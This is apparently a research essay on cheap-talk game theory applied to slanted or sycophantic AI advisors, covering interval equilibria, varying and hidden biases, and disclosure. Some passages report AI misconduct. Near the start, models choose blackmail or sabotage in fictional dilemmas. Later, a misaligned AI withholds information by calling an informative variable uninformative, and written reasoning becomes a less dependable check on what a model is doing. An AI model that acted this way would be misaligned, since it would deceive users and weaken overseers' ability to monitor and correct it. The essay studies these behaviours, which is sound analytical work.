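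Two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, were trained in all eight combinations of model, feedback dataset and training method, with two of each. The largest changes in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The starting model had a more lasting influence than the feedback data or the training method. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama whatever the feedback. Feedback therefore shifts a model's trade-off between honesty and kindness from a starting point set by earlier training. This difference between the models may not come from pretraining alone, because both had already been through instruction training. The training runs were also short.

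Murthy and colleagues also instructed larger commercial models to make the listener feel good. The inferred weights moved sharply towards a sycophantic pattern, and further than people's weights move given similar instructions. One sentence in a prompt can therefore override much of the weighting that training produced.

Developers also try to set a model's values directly, but what they teach in one setting often doesn't carry over to another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3 per cent. But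 training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

Training on different material carried over better. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises users about their own ethical dilemmas produced an equally good test result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also performed better in a separate audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The misbehaviour also depended on the character the model was playing, and was markedly more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

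In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that good behaviour in training isn't enough to tell which values a model has learned. They trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both identical alignment training, and the models generalised to different values. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) still described alignment training at Anthropic as often generalising poorly, and said that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

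Most of these experiments concern an AI's own misconduct rather than slanted advice. If slant behaves the same way, a developer who trained it out of answers about mortgages might leave it in answers about pensions, and a test with only mortgage questions would measure a bias of zero. However, the success of broader training suggests that models' objectives may become steadier in the long run. If a model learned principles and applied them everywhere, a constant $b$, or a $b$ of zero, would describe it better than it describes today's models.

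### When the prompt states the bias

The cleanest way to test a language model as a cheap talk sender is to state its objective, which removes the uncertainty about it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did this with eight models, which almost always announced the state $s$ plus the bias $b$. At $b=0.01$, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of $s+b$. Urging the models to maximise their payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

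This strategy reveals the state $s$ completely. The study's receiver was a statistical procedure that learned from the messages how reports related to states, so it subtracted the constant and recovered $s$. The sender gained nothing and lost $b^2$. The four reasoning models understood the game fairly well, and identified both players' ideal actions in 91 per cent of checks. When the prompt also gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. The four models without reasoning never stated a correct interval. Gemini sometimes gave the correct intervals even when the prompt named an impossible number of them, which suggests that it was calculating. The evidence doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 was calculating or filling in a familiar formula.

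Failing to use the intervals unprompted was not a mistake, because against this receiver the sender loses less from full revelation than from the equilibrium intervals. The receiver learns its rule from the messages the sender sends, which gives the sender the benefit of a commitment that the cheap talk model rules out. Against a user who believed every report, announcing $s+b$ would have been the sender's ideal strategy, and the user would have lost $b^2$. The models may have been best-responding to an imagined credulous user, or they may have read their ideal action off the payoff formula and reported it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the models never faced a receiver whose correction of their reports they knew and could respond to.

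The result supports treating the bias as constant when a shop or platform instructs its assistant, at least if the instruction is a number. The models applied the number uniformly across states, so a user who knew it could correct for it by subtracting it. In practice, instructions are more often like "promote our premium range", and the model has to decide how much weight to give that against the customer's interests. The experiments on context suggest that this weight would vary with the task.

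A bias acquired in training has no specified value, and the model hasn't been told about it. To test whether it works like $b$, a researcher could tell a model acting as an advisor that its users subtract 0.05 from its estimates, then 0.1, and see whether the estimates change. They would rise by the same amount if the model were pursuing a goal, and stay the same if the bias were only a habit. Hasani Balyani and colleagues propose a related experiment as their next step, in a setting where being vague would be an advantage. Reading the model's written reasoning is an alternative, but it is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

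## Cheap talk when the bias changes with the state or the context

A model whose priorities shift between a school essay and a video script has no single $b$, but cheap talk theory can handle a bias that varies. Suppose the sender's ideal action is $s+b(s)$, where $b(s)$ is a function that both players know. If the rest of the game stays the same, the sender's indifference at each cutoff gives the earlier recursion with $b(t_j)$ in place of the constant:

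$$t_{j+1}-t_j=(t_j-t_{j-1})+4b(t_j).$$

Each interval is longer than the one before it by four times the bias at the cutoff between them. When the bias varies with the state, this difference can grow or shrink from one cutoff to the next, and a negative bias makes the next interval shorter.

### What the original theorem already covers

Crawford and Sobel's general theorem already covers a bias that varies but never reaches zero, such as one that rises from 0.02 at the bottom of the scale to 0.06 at the top. The number of intervals still has a maximum in this case.

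If $b(s)$ is zero in some state, equilibria usually still have the interval form. Dilmé (2022) notes in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* that, with quadratic payoffs, this form requires only that the bias be zero in at most finitely many states and that the sender's ideal action rise with the state. The limit on the number of intervals may not hold, however. It depends on equilibrium actions being at least twice the smallest bias apart, and when the smallest bias is zero, there is no minimum distance between them.

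Whether the limit on the number of intervals disappears depends on the direction of the bias at the two ends of the scale. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, restates a theorem from an unpublished 2010 manuscript. If the bias points the same way in every state, the number of intervals always has a maximum. If the bias is outward, meaning that at both ends the sender wants actions at least as extreme as the receiver does, equilibria can have any number of intervals. If it is inward, meaning that at both ends the sender wants less extreme actions than the receiver does, there is a maximum in the examples Gordon works through.

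### An advisor drawn to the user's opinion

Sycophancy can produce an inward bias. Suppose the user has voiced an opinion $u$, and the advisor wants the user's action to be accurate but also close to that opinion. If the second concern has weight $k$, the advisor's payoff is

$$-(1-k)(a-s)^2-k(a-u)^2.$$

The sender's ideal action is $s+k(u-s)$, so its bias is $b(s)=k(u-s)$. This has the same form as the average slant of the advisor that endorses a share $q$ of its users' views, but $b(s)$ describes the sender's preferences rather than its reports.

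Let $k=0.1$ and $u=0.5$. The bias is 0.05 in state 0, zero in state 0.5 and −0.05 in state 1. The finest equilibrium has five intervals, with lengths 0.089, 0.253, 0.317, 0.253 and 0.089. At the first cutoff, 0.089, the bias is 0.041, so the second interval is 0.165 longer than the first. Above 0.5 the bias is negative, so the intervals get shorter.

The advice is therefore coarsest around what the user already believes. Every state between 0.34 and 0.66 leads to the same message, and the user responds by choosing 0.5, the action they would have chosen without advice. The conflict of interest is smallest in this region, where it never exceeds 0.016. The middle interval is long because of the conflict further out. The sender wants to overstate low states, and it has no incentive to do so only if each interval is longer than the one below it, so the intervals lengthen until the bias changes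 sign.

The receiver's expected loss is about 0.0055, 93 per cent less than under babbling. The average absolute bias across states is 0.025. A constant bias of 0.025 gives only four intervals, of length 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a loss of about 0.0083. Replacing the varying bias with a constant of the same average size would therefore overestimate the receiver's loss by half.

For a user with a less central opinion, the constant bias underestimates the loss instead. If a user has said 0.7 but still regards every state as equally likely, the intervals lengthen over the first seven tenths of the scale and can shrink only over the last three tenths. At most three intervals fit, with lengths 0.174, 0.385 and 0.441, and the loss is 0.0123. The average size of this bias is 0.029, but a constant bias of 0.029 would give four intervals and a loss of 0.0094. If the user's opinion is 1, the advisor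 can credibly send only two messages.

When the opinion is exactly 0.5, the recursion has a simple solution. A partition into $N$ intervals, with $N$ at least 2, exists if

$$k<\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(N-1)}\right).$$

An equilibrium with five intervals requires a pull below 0.146, and one with six requires a pull below 0.095, so a pull of 0.1 narrowly rules out six. Two intervals fit for any pull below 1, so this sycophant never reaches a point where silence is the only equilibrium, whereas a constant bias reaches it at 1/4.

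### Which of these equilibria would last

Gordon tests an equilibrium by starting the players close to it and letting each respond in turn to what the other did last. The equilibrium is stable if play returns to it. For an upward bias that satisfies a standard regularity condition, only the finest partition is stable, which supports the usual practice of assuming it. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) also finds that best-response dynamics lead to a single equilibrium under such a condition when players must use monotonic strategies.

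Gordon proves that under a symmetric inward bias, by contrast, the only stable equilibrium has one interval fewer than the maximum. One of his examples, with a parameter value of 0.05, matches the sycophant with $k=0.1$ and $u=0.5$ exactly. Its stable equilibrium has four intervals, of length 0.1875, 0.3125, 0.3125 and 0.1875, and a loss of 0.0062. The user's opinion is a cutoff in this equilibrium, so the advisor always tells the user whether the truth lies above or below it, and no message confirms 0.5.

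The case against the five-interval equilibrium is weak in practice, though. If all four cutoffs start slightly too high, each round of responses increases the error by only half a per cent. The error takes about 140 rounds to double, so the players could stay near five intervals for a long time. Even the four-interval equilibrium is more informative than the equilibrium under a constant bias of the same average size.

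### An advisor who exaggerates

If the sign is reversed, so that $b(s)=0.1(s-0.5)$, the advisor wants the user to choose a number further from 0.5 than the truth. It wants 0.83 when the truth is 0.8, and 0.17 when the truth is 0.2. The forecaster who reports 0.9 when the honest figure is 0.8, and 0.1 when it is 0.2, is also biased away from 0.5, although its reports change the outcome as well as the user's action.

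The bias is zero at 0.5, so 0.5 is an agreement state. Just above it, the advisor wants a slightly higher action than the user would take, so each interval must be a little longer than the one before. Below 0.5, the same happens in the other direction. Because the intervals get longer with distance from 0.5, those next to it can be arbitrarily short. With an inward bias they can't be, because the intervals have to get shorter with distance from 0.5, and their lengths would reach zero before they covered the scale.

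In the limit there are infinitely many intervals. The cutoffs lie at distances of 0.268, 0.144, 0.077 and so on from 0.5, each about 54 per cent of the one before, so the advisor can describe states near 0.5 almost exactly. The loss is about 0.0025, less than half the sycophant's, although the two advisors' biases are equally large in every state. Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, with a loss of 0.0056 for four intervals and 0.0033 for six. Gordon shows that no equilibrium with finitely many intervals is stable, and leaves open how to choose among those with infinitely many.

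Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, found this structure inside companies. Two division managers report local conditions to a headquarters that wants each division's decision to suit its own market but also wants the two decisions to match. Headquarters compromises more than either manager would like, so each manager exaggerates how unusual local conditions are. Measuring conditions from their average, a manager whose true conditions are $\theta$ wants headquarters to believe $\theta+b_C\theta$, where

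$$b_C=\frac{(2\lambda-1)\,\delta}{\lambda+\delta}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight the manager gives to their own division's profits, and $\delta$ is the importance of matching the decisions. When both are 0.6, $b_C$ is 0.1 and the cutoffs follow the same recursion as the advisor's above. If $\delta$ quadruples, $b_C$ rises to 0.16, because headquarters responds less to what each manager reports.

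Alonso and colleagues prove that the infinite equilibria give the highest expected joint surplus. They regard their model as easier to work with than the constant-bias example because it doesn't require working out how many intervals fit. So a constant bias isn't always the simplest choice, even if the only aim is to simplify the algebra.

The way an advisor competes may determine whether its bias points inwards, towards what people already expect, or outwards, away from it. Experts who care about their reputation lean inwards, but Dilmé cites work by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which forecasters in a winner-takes-all contest may exaggerate their information. If AI developers' incentives work similarly, a model trained to seem reliable and a model trained to stand out from its rivals could have opposite biases on the same question.

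### A formula for small biases

Solving the recursion exactly gets harder as $b(s)$ becomes more complicated, but Dilmé derives an approximation that needs only one integral. Let $\ell$ be the length of an interval. The next one has length $\ell+4b$, and its square is larger by about $8b\ell$ when the bias is small. This change happens over a distance of $\ell$, so the squared length changes at a rate of $8b$ per unit of the scale. Writing $c(s)$ for the squared length of the interval around $s$,

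$$c'(s)=8b(s).$$

Dilmé calls $c$ the coarseness of communication. In an efficient equilibrium, $c$ is as low as possible without being negative in any state, so it is zero in at least one state. That state is either an end of the scale or an agreement state where the bias points away from it on both sides. The receiver's loss is approximately the average of $c(s)/12$.

For the sycophant with $u=0.5$, the coarseness is $0.4s(1-s)$. It peaks at 0.1 in the middle of the scale, which gives an interval of length 0.316, close to the exact 0.317. The approximation also works well in the other cases.

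| Advisor | Bias $b(s)$ | Most intervals possible | Lowest loss | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans upwards everywhere | 0.025 | 4 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Drawn to an opinion of 0.5 | $0.1(0.5-s)$ | 5 | 0.0055 | 0.0056 |
| Drawn to an opinion of 0.7 | $0.1(0.7-s)$ | 3 | 0.0123 | 0.0122 |
| Exaggerates away from 0.5 | $0.1(s-0.5)$ | No limit | 0.0025 | 0.0028 |

When the coarseness is zero at the bottom of the scale, as it is in the first three rows, the loss simplifies to

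$$L_R\approx\frac{2}{3}\int_0^1(1-s)\,b(s)\,ds.$$

Bias in low states affects the loss most because it lengthens every interval above it. A bias that rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.06 gives a loss of about 0.011, while one that falls steadily from 0.06 to 0.02 gives about 0.016. Both biases average 0.04 and are positive in every state. A researcher who measured an advisor's bias on many questions and reported only the average would miss this difference.

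The weights also explain why weakening a bias can raise the loss, since a negative bias in high states lowers the integral. Suppose a developer halves the sycophant's pull towards 0.5, but only for states above 0.5. The user and the advisor now disagree less in those states and no more than before in the rest. Yet the finest equilibrium drops from five intervals to four, and the loss rises from 0.0055 to 0.0063. The downward pull in high states made the intervals shrink again, and with half of it gone they stay long.

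Dilmé proves a general version and illustrates it with a central banker whose long-term goal draws announcements towards the middle. Replacing this banker with one who is equally strict about low states but more lenient about high ones makes announcements about high states less precise. Cutting the bias by the same proportion in every state avoids this problem, because it reduces the coarseness everywhere by that proportion. On this account, a developer who removed sycophancy from good news but left it in bad news could make the advice less informative overall.

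That conclusion assumes that the sender best-responds, and the evidence casts doubt on whether language models do. The models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly announced their ideal action. A sycophant that did this would report $0.05+0.9s$, and a user who knew this rule could recover $s$ exactly. A partial cure for its sycophancy would then do no harm, as long as users learned the new rule.

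The user's own expectations matter too. Someone whose opinion is 0.5 probably thinks states near 0.5 are more likely than extreme ones. On hearing an interval, this user picks an action closer to 0.5 than the midpoint, which already gives the sycophant part of what it wants. Dilmé treats this as a bias of the receiver's own and subtracts it from the sender's. With a density $f$ the equation becomes

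$$c'(s)=8\left(b(s)-\frac{1}{12}\frac{f'(s)}{f(s)}\,c(s)\right).$$

If the user's beliefs follow a triangular distribution that peaks at 0.5, the longest intervals shrink from about 0.32 to about 0.22. But the user had less to learn to begin with, so the advice removes a slightly smaller share of the initial uncertainty, 91 per cent instead of 93.

### When the pull is strong

According to the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender and receiver always agree on which equilibrium is better when the bias is constant and payoffs are quadratic. With a strong inward bias, they no longer always agree. For example, if the sycophant's pull towards 0.5 is 0.6, there is an equilibrium in which it reports whether the state is above or below 0.5, and the user chooses 0.75 or 0.25 accordingly. The user's loss falls from 0.083 under babbling to 0.021, but the sycophant's loss rises from 0.013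 to 0.026, because it wants an action near the middle and the user no longer chooses one.

The sender nonetheless has no reason to deviate. If the state is 0.4, its ideal action is 0.46, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75. It would prefer that the user not ask. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, showed that, in general, communication helps the decision-maker and hurts the informed party when they disagree enough. For the sycophant, communication starts to hurt when the pull exceeds one half. Beyond that point, babbling is the only stable equilibrium by Gordon's test, so the informative one might not last.

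At a pull of 1, the sender wants the same action in every state. The reasoning behind the intervals no longer applies, because it requires the sender's ideal action to rise with the state. Many salespeople and lobbyists are in this position. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) analyses what such senders can communicate. A sender of this kind would always choose the message that benefits it most, so every message it uses in equilibrium must be equally good for it.

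The sender can still gain credibility by making its most self-serving message less informative. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other is bad. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the think tank knows which is. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if it is at least 75 per cent likely to be good, and at exactly 75 per cent is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing. Whichever reform is good, the think tank values reform 2 at 2, reform 1 at 1 and inaction at 0.

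Honest recommendations would fail, because the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right 75 per cent of the time, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent between passing it and doing nothing. If the lawmaker passes it half the time, the think tank expects a payoff of 1, the same as it gets from recommending reform 1, so it is willing to send either message. It recommends reform 1 only when that reform is good. Without communication, the lawmaker would do nothing and the think tank would get 0. If the think tank could commit to this rule in advance, and the lawmaker resolved ties in its favour, its expected payoff would be 5/3.

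No value of $b$ summarises this sender, and how much it can communicate doesn't depend on how closely its preferences match the lawmaker's. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study a sender that first chooses what to find out and then reports it as cheap talk. They show that with two states, a sender whose ranking of the actions never changes can be informative only if its ranking differs from the receiver's in both states. The think tank meets this condition. If it disliked reform 1 more than inaction, it would agree with the lawmaker more closely, because it would rank the options exactly as the lawmaker does when reform 2 is good, but then nothing it said could change the decision.

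Lyu and Suen conclude that communication depends on how each side's payoff from an action varies with the state. For example, a shop assistant might earn more from selling a warranty to customers who don't need it than to those who do. The customer gains more from buying when they need the warranty, so the assistant's gain and the customer's gain move in opposite directions across states. In Lyu and Suen's model, this rules out any communication, even though both want the sale when the customer needs the warranty.

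Equilibria like the think tank's are fragile. *Robust Communication* (2025) notes that a sender with such preferences has no positive incentive to be honest, because it is indifferent between all its equilibrium messages. A trained model is unlikely to be exactly indifferent, since training makes it favour some wordings over others, and even a slight preference would break the one-third mixture. The example is therefore better evidence that a sender with fixed preferences can give useful advice than it is of what a language model would do.

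### Context the user can see, and context only the advisor sees

The bias can also change with circumstances unrelated to the state, such as the task or the application in which the user asks. If the user can see the context and knows the bias that goes with it, the theory applies unchanged. Each context is a separate game with its own $b$ and its own intervals, and the same word can mean different things in different games.

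Suppose an assistant has a constant bias of 0.04 in a general application and 0.12 in a shop's application, and the user consults each equally often. The assistant uses four messages in the general application but only two in the shop's, where "low" means below 0.26. The user's average loss is 0.0242. A constant bias at the average, 0.08, would give a similar loss of 0.0263. The average bias is a fair guide here because the loss from a small constant bias is roughly a third of the bias, so the average loss is nearly the same as the loss at the average bias.

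The average bias does not predict the loss when the bias changes direction between contexts. If the bias is 0.08 in one context and −0.08 in the other, the average is zero, which would predict full revelation, but the actual loss is 0.0263 in both. A researcher therefore has to average the sizes of the biases and ignore their signs or, better, calculate the loss in each context and average those. The user's stated opinion is a context the user knows, so an advisor biased toward it can still be quite informative, provided the user also knows how strong the bias is.

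The analysis changes if only the advisor can see the context, because the user then doesn't know the bias. A shop might give its assistant a sales instruction that customers never read, or a developer might change the reward without announcing it. The advisor's preferences over actions depend only on its ideal action, $s+b$. A state of 0.58 with a bias of 0.04 and a state of 0.50 with a bias of 0.12 both make 0.62 ideal, so the advisor has no reason to send different messages in the two cases. The user can learn about $s+b$ from a message, but can't tell how much of it comes from the state and how much from the bias.

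Much of the variation in language models falls between these two cases. A user who asks for help with a school essay knows the context, but not that it shifts the model's priorities, or by how much. Seeing the context helps only if the user also knows the bias that comes with it. Publishing an assistant's instructions would make a hidden context visible, but customers who read "promote our premium range" still wouldn't know whether to subtract 0.04 or 0.12.

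## When the receiver does not know the bias or misjudges it

A customer who can't tell whether an assistant's bias is 0.04 or 0.12 may still know how likely each one is. This customer will misread individual messages and lose information, but the errors cancel on average. A customer who is sure the assistant has no bias when its bias is 0.12 is worse off, because the errors all go in the same direction. Economists have studied both cases and predict quite different outcomes.

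### Correct odds over a hidden bias

Suppose the assistant knows its own bias, and the customer knows only that 0.04 and 0.12 are equally likely. The customer's response depends on the message alone, so both kinds of assistant choose from the same set of actions. If $m$ is the midpoint of two neighbouring actions, the mildly biased assistant switches from the lower to the higher at $m-0.04$, and the strongly biased one at $m-0.12$. Each message can therefore come from two overlapping intervals of states, one for each bias, and the customer chooses the average state across both.

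At most three messages are possible, and they lead to the actions 0.04, 0.20 and 0.68. The mildly biased assistant switches messages at states 0.08 and 0.40. The strongly biased assistant never sends the lowest message, because even in state 0 its ideal action is slightly closer to 0.20 than to 0.04. It switches from the middle message to the highest at state 0.32.

| Assistant's bias | Customer's loss if the bias is known | Customer's loss if it is hidden |
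|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0217 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0298 |
| Average | 0.0242 | 0.0257 |

Hiding the bias from the customer makes the strongly biased assistant more informative, because its two intervals become closer to equal. It makes the mildly biased assistant less informative, and in this example that loss is larger than the gain.

Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, show that any doubt about an analyst's incentives makes full revelation impossible, even for an analyst who has no bias. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose interests match the investor's can credibly convey bad news but never good news.

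For example, suppose half of all analysts have no bias and the other half have an upward bias of at least 0.6. In one equilibrium, unbiased analysts report every state below 0.586 exactly and say "high" for every state above it. Biased analysts always say "high". Investors respond to "high" with an action of 0.586, the average state behind that message. An unbiased analyst who sees a state of 0.9 cannot convey it, because biased analysts would copy any message that led to a higher action. Investors' expected loss is 0.057, compared with 0.042 if they could tell the two kinds of analyst apart.

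A misaligned advisor can also exploit the receiver's doubt about its alignment by withholding information. In one case analysed in *Friend or Foe*, a misaligned AI does best by reporting that an informative variable is uninformative, which is the same report an aligned AI would give if the variable really were uninformative.

### When hiding the bias helps both sides

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find many cases in which the advisor and the receiver both do better when the advisor's bias is not disclosed. In some of these cases, mandatory disclosure prevents any meaningful communication.

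The effect is easiest to see when the user doesn't know the direction of the bias. Let the bias be 0.25 upwards or 0.25 downwards, with equal probability. If the advisor has to disclose which, the only equilibrium is babbling, because 0.25 is the threshold for silence. If the direction stays hidden, there is an equilibrium with two messages. The upward-leaning advisor says "high" in every state above 0.25, and the downward-leaning one says it only above 0.75. The user's best response to "high" is the average state behind it,

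$$\frac{0.75\times0.625+0.25\times0.875}{0.75+0.25}=0.6875,$$

and by symmetry the best response to "low" is 0.3125. The midpoint of these actions is 0.5. This is the ideal action of the upward-leaning advisor in state 0.25 and of the downward-leaning advisor in state 0.75, so each is indifferent at its own cutoff.

When the user doesn't know the direction of the bias, the user's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.048 and the advisor's from 0.146 to 0.064. The user gives "high" some weight because it may come from an advisor who was reluctant to say it. The action is also 0.09 closer on average to what the advisor wants, which never happens when the bias is known. More generally, if the bias has size $b$ in either direction, the user's two actions are $\tfrac14-b^2$ above and below 0.5. This equilibrium therefore exists for any $b$ below one half, which is twice the usual threshold.

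*To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, an earlier paper by one of the same economists, Li, considers biases of unknown direction. It finds that disclosure never benefits either side, and that the decision-maker does better when the bias is smaller or the two directions are more evenly balanced. In the example with 0.04 and 0.12, where both biases point upwards, disclosure helped the customer slightly. Whether a user should want disclosure can therefore depend on whether they are unsure of the bias's direction or its size.

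Uncertainty about the bias also affects whether the user should let the advisor make the decision. If the advisor decides, it chooses $s+b$ and the user loses $b^2$. With a known bias of 0.25, the loss from delegating is 0.0625, which is less than the 0.083 from babbling. If the direction of the bias is hidden, the loss from delegating is still 0.0625, but the loss from asking for advice is only 0.048. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) shows that a decision-maker who is uncertain about the bias may prefer advice to delegation, in contrast to an earlier result by Dessein.

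These results assume that the advisor knows its own bias and exploits it. A language model may have acquired a slant in training and have no information about it. Suppose the slant, again 0.04 or 0.12 with equal probability, is in the model's estimate of the state, and the model reports that estimate honestly. A user who subtracts 0.08 is then 0.04 too high or too low. The expected loss is 0.0016, about a sixteenth of the loss when a strategic assistant hides the same two biases. Such a model couldn't disclose its slant if asked, so users would have to learn how likely each slant is from outside tests.

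When the sender knows its own motives, even a large average bias can be harmless if the receiver can predict it. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) analyses a sender that incurs a penalty for departing from the literal truth. In one extension, the sender gains from raising the receiver's estimate, but only the sender knows by how much. The average gain determines the average slant but doesn't affect how much the receiver learns, because the receiver subtracts that slant. Variation in the gain does reduce how much the receiver learns.

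In a simple version, the literal report is exact and the sender is penalised only for departing from it, with a weight of 1. If the state and the sender's gain both have a variance of 1, the report removes 68 per cent of the receiver's uncertainty, whatever the average gain is. If the standard deviation of the gain doubles, this falls to 50 per cent. With such an advisor, the receiver would therefore lose more information from an inconsistent slant than from a large one.

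### Advisors who want to look unbiased

When customers cannot tell which advisors are biased, unbiased advisors can also give misleading advice. Suppose half of all advisors always recommend a product, while the other half recommend it only if it is good, which it is half of the time. A customer who hears "buy" lowers their estimate of the probability that the advisor is unbiased from 50 per cent to 33 per cent, while one who hears "don't buy" raises it to 100 per cent. An unbiased advisor who wants customers to listen next time may therefore advise against a good product.

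Chung and Harbaugh (2017), in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, trace this idea to a 2001 paper by Morris. They also cite Sobel's 1985 finding that how much a decision-maker discounts a recommendation depends on the expert's gain from pushing it relative to the damage to the expert's reputation. In their own model, the expert meets the decision-maker only once, and an expert who looks biased immediately loses a sale.

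The expert in this game knows which of two products is good and recommends one. The customer can buy either product or walk away, in which case the expert earns nothing. The value of walking away is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the customer learns it after hearing the recommendation. If a good product is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the customer accepts a recommendation with a probability equal to the chance that it is right.

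Suppose the expert earns 1.5 for selling product A and 1 for selling product B, and the customer knows this. An expert with no reluctance to lie would recommend A in half of the cases where B is better. Its recommendations of A would then be right two thirds of the time, and the customer would accept them two thirds of the time. Its recommendations of B would always be right, and the customer would always accept them. Either recommendation would earn the expert 1 on average, so it would have no reason to lie more or less often.

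Now suppose only a quarter of experts have this bias, the rest earn the same from both products, and customers can't tell which experts are biased. In equilibrium the biased expert always recommends A. The unbiased expert recommends B a third of the time when A is better, because otherwise customers would accept B more readily than A. Recommendations of A and of B are each right 75 per cent of the time. Disclosing each expert's incentives would raise overall accuracy to 94 per cent, so hiding the bias does harm in this game.

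Chung and Harbaugh tested the theory on people, using a version of the game that allows for varying reluctance to lie. Biased experts lied significantly more often in favour of the product they were paid more to recommend, and decision-makers were significantly less likely to accept a recommendation of it. When decision-makers were unsure about the expert's incentives, unbiased experts tended to recommend the other product, as predicted. Decision-makers did not discount those recommendations enough. They seem to have watched for bias towards the first product and overlooked the pressure on unbiased experts to recommend the second.

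Even experts whom everyone knew to be unbiased recommended the product that the customer already favoured, sometimes when they knew it was the worse one. Suppose product A is worth 1 if it is good, and product B is worth only 0.8 if it is good. An expert who earns the same from both and has no reluctance to lie would recommend A in a quarter of the cases where B is better. This behaviour resembles sycophancy, but the expert's motive is to stop the customer from walking away, and it arises without any training on the customer's approval. Disclosure can't remove it, because the expert has no bias to disclose.

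### Disclosure in practice

In equilibrium models, people who learn about a bias know how to correct for it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, summarise experiments in which people often did not. In one, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from a better-informed advisor. Some advisors earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisors exaggerated more when they had to disclose this conflict of interest, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, so disclosure raised the advisors' earnings and lowered the estimators'.

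This may be partly because disclosure makes advisors feel free to exaggerate. Participants in a follow-up study judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. A smaller group of advisors instead moderated their advice because they expected clients to ignore an obvious exaggeration.

Disclosing an advisor's bias can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, people chose between two die rolls for prizes, and one roll had more than twice the expected value of the other. Some advisors gained only if the chooser took the worse roll. When these advisors recommended the worse roll, 52 per cent of choosers followed the advice without disclosure and 81 per cent with it. Choosers who received disclosures trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the advisor and more discomfort about refusing.

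The pressure fell when an outside source told the choosers about the bias privately, when they could decide in private, and when they had time to think. These experiments didn't test chatbots, but if people feel similar pressure from one, an independent report on a model's bias should work better than a statement by the model during the conversation.

Competition between advisors can also restrain them. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report a coin-jar experiment in which advisors cared about their reputations. They argue that mandatory disclosure can make conflicts of interest worse, and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. But in Karakoç's (2022) model in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, a decision-maker who is worried enough about extreme bias may do better with one expert than with two.

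*Advisors with hidden motives* (2025) studies an advisor who shows a buyer verifiable evidence, so this isn't cheap talk. Forcing the advisor to reveal how profitable a sale would be may lead the advisor to show more evidence or less, depending on the curvature of the buyer's demand curve.

### Users who misjudge the slant

The other failure is a wrong belief about the bias. Suppose an advisor reports $s+k$, where $k$ is the slant, and the user subtracts the slant they expect, $\hat k$. The user's action is

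$$a=s+k-\hat k.$$

A slant of 0.12 does no harm to a user who expects it, but a user who expects none will choose an action 0.12 too high. An honest report can also mislead users who expect a slant. If a developer removed the slant without telling anyone, users who had learned to subtract 0.12 would choose actions 0.12 too low. Bertomeu and Cheynel similarly distinguish untrue messages from deceptive ones.

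Some people trust advice too much even when they know the advisor's incentives. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) calls this credulity, citing work by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, among others. When some users are credulous, a strategic advisor also changes what it says to everyone else.

Suppose a share $q$ of users take every report at face value, while the rest work out the slant and subtract it. The advisor can't tell them apart, and the scale has no upper end. A slightly higher report brings the credulous users' action closer to the advisor's ideal as long as $k$ is below $b$, and takes it further away once $k$ is above $b$. It also raises the other users' action, which in equilibrium equals $s$ and is always $b$ too low for the advisor. These effects balance when

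$$(1-q)\,b=q\,(k-b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{b}{q}.$$

With a bias of 0.04 and a fifth of users credulous, the advisor overstates everything by 0.2, five times its bias. The sophisticated users subtract 0.2 and learn the state exactly, while the credulous ones choose actions 0.2 too high. The slant grows as credulous users become rarer, reaching 0.4 when they are a tenth of users, because the advisor cares less about overshooting with them. So the slant of a report can be a very poor measure of the advisor's bias, even when the advisor is fully strategic.

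If every user is credulous, $q$ is 1 and the slant equals the bias, as it did for the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested.

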